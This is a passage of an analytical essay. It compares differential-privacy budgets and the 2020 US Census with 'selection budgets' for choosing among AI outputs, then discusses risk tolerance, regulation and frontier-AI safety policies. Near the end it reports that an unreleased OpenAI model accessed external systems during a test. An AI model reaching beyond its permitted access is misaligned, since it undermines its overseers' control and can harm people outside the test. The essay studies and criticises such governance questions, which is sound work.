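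In one example, an analyst with $30,000 wants to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. This is possible with about 20,000 participants and an ε of 0.0083 if E is at most about $182. Smokers might fear that their insurer will find out they smoke and charge them $1,274 more. If they think there is a 20% chance of this even without taking part in the study, E is about $255, and the analyst can't afford the study at any ε.

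The same method can set the utility's selection budget. Suppose a burst main costs residents $2 million. Ten thousand unselected patches would cause 0.00001 bursts on average, so E is $20 for the whole town. Selection with k bits adds at most (2^k − 1) × $20. If the utility sets aside B dollars to compensate residents for this added risk, then

k ≤ log2(1 + B/E).

With $5,000, the utility can afford just under 8 bits, which is above its 7.3-bit floor. All 10 bits would cost about $20,000. This is the earlier ceiling for expected cost, except that the utility's willingness to pay now sets the tolerated cost.

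The result still depends heavily on h. If the harm rate were 100 times higher, E would be $2,000 and the same $5,000 would pay for only 1.8 bits. The payments are also suspiciously small. At 7.3 bits, each person in a town of 50,000 would receive about 6 cents. Many people would want far more than that to accept even a tiny chance of a disaster, and an expected cost doesn't reflect this.

### Trading accuracy against privacy for everyone

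Individual payments don't fit national statistics well, because everyone shares the same published figures and the same ε. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, therefore treat the choice of ε as one for society. According to *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020), they regard privacy loss and the usefulness of data as public goods and ask what a social planner would choose. The planner would raise ε as long as society valued the extra accuracy more than the lost privacy.

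A planner could choose the number of draws for the utility in the same way. Suppose a working patch is worth $10 and the selector is perfect. After n draws, one more draw raises the chance of success by 0.5% × 0.995^n and adds at most 0.2 cents of expected harm. The expected benefit of another draw falls to 0.2 cents after about 642 draws, or 9.3 bits.

If h were ten times higher, the planner would stop at about 183 draws. But over 10,000 jobs, that many draws could bring a 1.8% chance of a burst main, and the utility tolerates only 1%. Weighing costs against benefits can therefore lead to more risk than people have agreed to accept. The utility should keep the tolerance as a limit and use this calculation only to choose a budget below it.

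Another paper, *Differential Privacy* (2015), uses a method from estimation theory to set the budget from accuracy alone. Analysts state how wide a confidence interval they can accept and how sure they need to be. To get the count of empty homes right to within ten, 95% of the time, the utility would need an ε of about 0.3. This corresponds to the floor of a selection budget, which is the minimum the task needs and may or may not be safe.

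### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the detailed 2020 population figures that states use to draw voting districts. Its officials argued that faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics. The bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set the privacy budget, ε. Only senior career executives sit on this committee, according to the bureau's *New DAS Phase*.

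The value rose more than fourfold between the early test data and the final decision of June 2021.

| Data | ε for people | ε for housing | Total | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four test releases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Test release of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 28.3 |

The first two rows come from the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), which reports that the committee chose the April values after more than 600 experimental runs. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* gives the accuracy target for those values. In any area with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be accurate to within five percentage points at least 95%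 of the time.

The final values come from the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021). Most of the last increase in the budget went to counts of total population and of race and ethnicity, where users had asked for more accuracy. The bureau said that the committee had considered a broad range of factors. It published an accuracy requirement but didn't say what chance of identifying someone it would tolerate.

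An ε of 19.61 allows one person's data to make a result about 330 million times as likely. The bureau used a relaxed form of differential privacy, in which the ratio can exceed this limit with a very small probability. In a 2021 report by News Center Maine, the demographer Steven Ruggles said that the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high value as "pointless". He has a point about the guarantee, because a ratio that large rules out almost nothing. But the ratio is a worst case, added up over every published table, and the noise may protect people much better than the bound suggests. Similarly, a utility with a 100% bound on harm might never burst a main, but its budget would give no reason to expect that.

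The bureau had settled on a high value before. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) quotes bureau researchers on an earlier project, in which ε was chosen from graphs of privacy against accuracy and ended up far higher than the creators of differential privacy had envisioned. It also finds much less guidance on choosing a large ε than on choosing one below 1.

Other critics thought the bureau was adding too much noise. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was dropped and states drew their maps from the noisy data. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued in 2025 to force the release of new results. A court ruled that the group had missed the deadline, and it refiled to challenge a different technique.

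The Department of Commerce then banned the method. Its order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June 2026, forbids the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. They must instead publish coarser figures, for example by rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the department allowed no public comment and overrode its agencies' technical expertise.

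The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports that the bureau's leaders read the ban as covering all formally private methods. The published 2020 figures will stay as they are, and the bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). John Abowd, co-author of the economic analysis, led the bureau's adoption of differential privacy when he was its chief scientist. He expects the 2030 redistricting data to lose so much detail that most mapmakers will find it unusable. The ban has already delayed results from the bureau's main annual survey. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the bureau published the first 2025 results six weeks late, at the end of October 2026, and had set no date for the next ones.

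Rounding may protect people in many cases, but it can't satisfy differential privacy for any ε. If the utility rounds its count of empty homes to the nearest ten, 24 becomes 20 and 25 becomes 30. A burglar who knows about every home but one, and knows that 24 of them are empty, can then tell for certain whether the last one is empty. Banning randomness would likewise remove a quantilizer's cap.

### Keeping a running total

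The bureau could fix its budget for the redistricting data in one decision, but analysts who ask a series of questions usually choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and they may want to use more of the budget on a surprising result. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers et al., 2016) introduces two tools for tracking the budget in this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed total, adds up the ε of each query, and stops the analysis if the next query would push the sum over the total. A privacy odometer sets no limit and only reports how much the analysts have used.

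Simply adding the ε values provably remains valid even if analysts choose each ε after seeing earlier answers. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a system that tracks privacy while a program runs, notes that this flexibility requires no extra privacy budget.

The utility's limit of ten million draws works like a filter. After six million draws, an odometer would show that the bound on the risk had reached 0.6%, but managers could ignore the reading. Both tools count how much selection the utility has used, so neither would reveal an error in the utility's estimate of h.

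Privacy researchers also have a tighter way to add up budgets, called advanced composition. If each release changes every probability by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction, the increases and decreases partly cancel. Apart from a failure probability of η, the total over N releases is at most

ε × √(2N × ln(1/η)) + N × ε × (e^ε − 1).

For small ε, this grows much more slowly than N × ε. *DDUO* notes that filters and odometers have slightly worse constants under advanced composition.

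Advanced composition could help the utility when harm depends on the whole sequence of patches, where simple addition left only 0.001 bits per decision. If the utility reserves 0.1% of its 1% tolerance for η, it can use about 0.019 bits per decision. Advanced composition doesn't cover quantilizers, because they reduce the probability of discarded patches to zero. The utility would instead have to make the better half of patches about 1.3% more likely and the worse half 1.3% less likely. That raises the average score by 0.011 standard deviations, compared with 0.0024 for quantilizing each patch at 0.001 bits and 0.034 for quantilizing complete plans. None of these would make anywhere near 80% of patches work.

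A company that collects data every day would soon use up a fixed budget, so it may want to reset the budget regularly. If a phone maker allows an ε of 4 per person and resets it every midnight, each person's total can reach 1,460 in a year. The daily limit gives some protection to what someone did on a single day, but much less to a habit that shows up over months. A utility that renewed its 1% tolerance every year would likewise accept a risk of almost 10% over a decade.

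### Publishing the choice

In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" where organizations could learn from each other's choices. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) quotes their proposal and adds that a registry could encourage good practice across the industry. Until one existed, the nearest substitute was Ted's blog post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Its main list includes only projects that publish their parameters and what they count as one unit of data. Projects that say they use differential privacy but don't publish these details are listed separately at the end.

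A register now exists, announced in OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed hosting it. The group behind the plan was still revising it in March 2026, according to OpenDP's page *References and resources* (2026). Organizations report their own deployments, and Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* names Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office among the participants. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), people who work with differential privacy welcomed the idea but pointed to the effort and risk of publishing their choices. The organizations with the weakest protection may therefore be the least likely to take part.

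Buyers also need to know what a privacy claim means. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's official guidance, finalized in March 2025, and is meant to help organizations judge such claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database.

A published ε means little unless readers know whether it covers one day of a person's data or all of it. A published selection budget would need even more explanation. A ten-bit budget could be safe in one deployment and reckless in another, so the utility would also have to publish its base distribution, what counts as one decision, the number of decisions, and its evidence for h.

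### Where the comparison fails

The designer of a private method knows exactly how much noise it adds, so anyone can check ε without measuring how often privacy breaches occur. The utility can be equally sure of its cap if it uses best-of-n. But people who join a study mainly need to know how much joining adds to a risk they already face, while residents need to know the total risk from new patches, because they would face none if the utility didn't install any. The total risk depends on h, which is far less certain than the cap.

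Rules of thumb for ε therefore don't carry over to optimization budgets. Hsu and colleagues mention the common argument that an ε of 0.1 (0.14 bits) is sensible because raising the probability of a very unlikely event by 10% is a minor concern. The utility's floor of 7.3 bits corresponds to an ε of 5.1, which many privacy researchers would consider too high, but it is well below the utility's ceiling. For a source with an h of one in a million, the ceiling is zero, so even 0.14 bits would be too much.

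Privacy budgets also protect people from the consequences of contributing their own data, and the payments that Hsu and colleagues calculate cover only the risk that joining adds. A study might find that people in a certain town are likely to have cancer, which could harm every resident, including those who refused to join. Hsu and colleagues leave this harm out of the payments and assume that some authority has already decided to run the study. Nearly all the harm from the utility's patches likewise falls on people whether or not they contribute data. A burst main can flood the home of someone who has never heard of the system, and withholding their data would not have prevented it.

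## Who should decide how much harm risk to accept?

The ceiling formula combines three decisions that different people should make. The tolerated harm probability, δ, is a value judgement about how much danger is worth accepting for better patches. The base harm rate, h, is a factual estimate. Given both numbers and the number of patches the utility will install, the number of bits follows from arithmetic that anyone can check.

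Engineers have no special authority over δ. An expert on pumps can tell residents how often mains burst, but not how many bursts they should accept in exchange for lower bills. A vote can't settle h, because residents' opinions don't change how often mains burst. The best people to estimate h are those who have access to the source and its test results, know how pipes fail, and don't profit from a low estimate.

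Estimating h still involves some value judgements, such as whether a day of brown water counts as serious harm and how confident the testers must be before they rely on a clean test. The people who set δ should make these judgements too, before anyone starts estimating.

### When the developer decides everything

Suppose the company that sells the patching system sets δ, estimates h and calculates the budget. It wants to offer best-of-10,000, which uses 13.3 bits. If h is one in a billion, that allows a 10% chance of a burst main over 10,000 patches. The company could announce a 10% tolerance, but residents would probably object. It could also keep the tolerance at 1% and lower its estimate of h to one in ten billion, which nobody could disprove from the records of past patches because they are far too short.

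Publishing δ does little to restrain a company that also chooses h, even if the company doesn't lie. Engineers can honestly differ a thousandfold about h, as in the earlier example, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 3.3 to 13.3 bits. Managers who want to sell the system may find the more optimistic estimates more convincing.

Outside auditors could help. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, and between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce it. 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These are opinions about audits in general, though, and an auditor can't measure a rate of one in a billion any more easily than the company can. An auditor who needs the company's next contract also has a reason to accept its estimate, so someone other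 than the company should choose and pay the auditor.

### How other industries set a tolerable risk

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that a failure able to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from the historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that one per ten million equally among them.

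The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the dangers people already face. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of accidental death. That limit comes to about one in 2 million per year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses two limits, set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year is normally unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million per year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an organization may impose the risk only if it has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth.

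To apply these standards to the water utility, we need to know how often a burst main kills someone. Suppose the utility installs its 10,000 patches in one year, and a burst somewhere in the system has a one-in-100 chance of killing the resident in the most dangerous spot. This figure, like the others, is invented. Limiting that resident's risk to one in 10,000 allows a 1% chance of a burst, which is the δ the utility has been using.

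| Standard applied to the utility | Tolerated chance of a burst (δ) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public: 1 in 10,000 per year | 1% | 10 bits |
| British broadly acceptable risk: 1 in a million per year | 0.01% | 3.3 bits |
| US nuclear goal: about 1 in 2 million per year | 0.005% | 2.3 bits |
| Aviation: 1 in a billion per hour of operation | 0.0009% | −0.2 bits |

Only the first standard allows the 7.3 bits that the task needs. At 7.3 bits, the resident's risk is about one in 62,000 per year, which falls between the two British limits. The utility would therefore have to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further. It couldn't use all 10 bits just because the upper limit allows them, since the last 2.7 bits would make the risk about six times as high.

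The British limit also applies to the total risk that the utility imposes on a resident. If its old pipes already account for half of the limit, the patches can add only the other half, and the ceiling falls by one bit.

Standards for one person's risk can miss disasters that kill many people at once. The Health and Safety Executive therefore regards a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 per year. If faulty patches could cause such an accident by releasing chlorine gas, and did so as rarely as they burst mains, the ceiling would be 4.3 bits.

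Each of these industries set its number partly by judgment. The aviation figure depends on a rough guess that there are 100 catastrophic failures, and the nuclear commission could have chosen 1% or 0.01% instead of 0.1%. But people outside the companies could see the numbers and argue about them, and manufacturers had to design to a limit they hadn't chosen.

### Many systems, one tolerance

A burst main harms people in one town, so each town can apply a limit on individual risk separately. Harms such as a national blackout or a pandemic are different, because every system that could cause one exposes the same people. If M systems share a total tolerance of Δ and each makes N decisions, the ceiling for each is

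k ≤ log2(Δ / (M × N × h)).

If the total accepted risk is fixed, each doubling of the number of systems reduces every system's budget by one bit. Suppose the country will accept a 1% chance that at least one utility's patches cause a serious harm. Ten utilities like the one in our example could use 6.6 bits each, 100 could use 3.3, and 1,000 could use none. At most six could keep the 7.3 bits they each need. If 1,000 utilities each had a separate 1% tolerance and used all of it, the country should expect about ten serious harms.

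Safety goals for single plants have the same weakness, because the total risk grows with the number of plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. With about 94 reactors running, this allows nearly a 1% chance of core damage somewhere in the country each year, and ten times as many reactors would allow nearly 10%.

Equal shares are simple but wasteful, since some systems do more valuable work than others or draw from safer sources. A regulator could issue allowances and let operators trade them. Each allowance should cover a set amount of expected harm, which is the number of draws multiplied by h. Trading would make a low estimate of h worth money, though, which would give operators even more reason to underestimate it.

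The regulator also has to decide what counts as one system. If every registered product gets its own share of the tolerance, a company can register the same product ten times to get ten shares. Allocating shares per decision or per unit of expected harm avoids this. The regulator should also reserve part of the tolerance for new systems, or the first operators will use it all.

When many operators use the same AI model, their failures may happen at the same time. The limit on the chance of any harm still holds, but it counts one burst water main the same as 1,000 on the same day. A regulator who cares about the difference needs a separate, stricter limit for widespread failures, like the British rule for accidents that kill 50 people.

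### Who should set the tolerance?

Developers know their systems best and can react within days when they discover a new danger. They also know what customers lose when a budget is too tight, which outsiders easily overlook. But developers receive most of the profit from extra selection and bear little of the harm. A cautious company may also lose business to a reckless one. OpenAI acknowledges this last problem in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). The company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

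A regulator can impose the same limit on every competitor. It can also divide the country's total tolerance for harm among companies, which no single company can do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues for mandatory national safety requirements on behalf of OpenAI. A developer's request for regulation is notable, although large companies can often afford compliance more easily than small rivals. Regulators may lack the staff to judge technical claims, and politicians can overrule regulators who have that expertise, as happened with the noise the Census Bureau added to its statistics to protect privacy.

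Insurers and courts would put a price on risk instead of setting a limit. At $2 million per burst, the expected damage over the utility's deployment is at most $3,200 at 7.3 bits and $20,000 at 10 bits. A premium based on these figures would encourage the utility to use no more bits than it needs. The insurer also wants an accurate estimate of h, because it loses money if the estimate is too low.

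This works best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to price and are small enough for the company responsible to pay for. Insurers have no claims history for events that happen once in a billion decisions. If an accident would cost $10 billion and the company has only $100 million, it can ignore 99% of the damage. A company weighing costs and benefits would then tolerate 100 times as much expected harm, which adds 6.6 bits to its optimization budget. Courts also act only after the harm has happened, and victims may find it hard to prove that selection caused a particular patch.

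Residents have the strongest moral claim to decide, because their homes would flood. They may also know things the engineers don't, such as which streets have old pipes or where people depend on home dialysis. But requiring every resident to agree would let any one of them veto a patch, even one that makes everyone safer. Local consent also can't work for a harm that crosses borders, since no community can accept it on behalf of the others.

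A citizens' assembly consults the public without asking for everyone's consent. Organizers choose residents at random, give them time to question experts, and ask them to recommend a tolerance. The members are less likely than managers to have a stake in the answer, and better informed than people who answer a quick poll. The way the organizers present the risk may still influence their recommendation. For a deployment of 10,000 patches, a one-in-a-million chance of a burst per patch is practically the same as a 1% chance over the whole deployment, but the 1% chance sounds worse. The organizers should therefore present both figures.

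In the utility's case, the most defensible arrangement gives each decision to the people with the best claim to make it. A regulator would set δ after public deliberation that gives extra weight to the residents most at risk. Independent assessors would estimate h. The utility could then choose any budget below the resulting ceiling, and liability would give it a reason to stay well below it.

### ARIA's plan for agreeing on a threshold

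The first plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme included a process of this kind. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed that diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications. They would also decide whether each new deployment, release or publication should go ahead, using the safety guarantees that the programme's tools had calculated. ARIA expected to fund two to four social science teams to develop ways of setting the thresholds and holding people accountable.

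A specification might limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Dalrymple gave no value for that limit. This definition of harm suits a selection budget because it doesn't subtract the accidents a system prevents from those it causes.

The plan also called for quantitative bargaining solutions, which are formulas for combining what different groups want. The choice of formula can determine whether a deployment happens. Suppose three equally large groups of residents would tolerate a 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% chance of a burst main, respectively. Using the median, 0.1%, would allow 6.6 bits, which is too few for the task. Using the average, 0.37%, would allow 8.5 bits, which is enough for the utility to go ahead.

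The best-known bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the option that maximizes the product of every group's gain compared with no agreement. If the residents beside the mains gain nothing from cheaper pumping, the product can't exceed zero, so there is no deal unless the utility compensates them.

ARIA revised the programme in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on the original workflow had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal verification. The revised plan keeps the deliberation over acceptable risk and the bargaining solutions, and adds cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. It no longer mentions go/no-go decisions by stakeholders.

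The new plan puts more emphasis on whether outsiders can trust a result. For example, a regulator who receives a proof from a vendor needs to know that it applies to the system the vendor is actually selling. Ammann also asks which institutions could keep such systems accountable and open to challenge. The list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations, so the programme could in principle try this process on a real utility.

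### What the rules said in 2026

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, has the most detailed rules on accepting risk. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must do the following:

- estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk
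- define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do
- explain why a model that meets their criteria is acceptably safe
- add a safety margin for errors and future changes
- go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable

The companies choose the tiers and the margin themselves. The rules on accepting risk set no maximum probability of harm and no limit on optimization. The code also accepts a rating such as "moderate" instead of a numerical estimate, and nobody could calculate a selection budget from that. If "moderate" covered everything from one in a billion to one in ten million, the ceiling would be uncertain by 6.6 bits. The code's examples of safeguards do include techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees, so a company could choose to use a selection budget.

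CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing the criteria in advance stops companies from relaxing them just before a release. This is an improvement on July 2025, when CSET described acceptable risk thresholds as "almost universally undefined". But companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in limited circumstances, so the public may never learn how much risk a company accepted on its behalf.

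California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these risks and the systemic risks in EU law.

Developers have also written their own safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping risk at an acceptable level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the European code. These policies mostly set thresholds for a model's abilities, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. xAI's August 2025 policy did set a numerical limit, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted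 questions, but this limits the rate of bad answers, most of which don't lead to a catastrophe.

A company can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI began to do so in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was tightening its controls, but a voluntary policy would not prevent it from loosening them later.

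In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

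卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review process. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and independently assesses the risk, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The process separates the estimate of risk from the people who want the run to continue, much as the utility should separate h from its sales targets. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and 卜 mentions no maximum harm probability that they must apply.

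OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its internal advisory group may review decisions about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. The committee is more independent than the training team, but it doesn't represent the people outside the company who would suffer the harm.

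Other measures rely on auditors. Illinois has an audit law, and a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, but can't say whether it accepted too much risk unless somebody has set a limit. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could set such a limit, though developers would then be choosing it together instead of separately.

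OpenAI's November proposal comes closest to a cap. The company wants limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and it says how far they should go is a question "society must answer". It gives no figure, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

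OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores also don't capture selection among outputs. Without changing a model's perplexity, a company could draw a million outputs for each job and use the highest-scoring one, which is about 20 bits of optimization.
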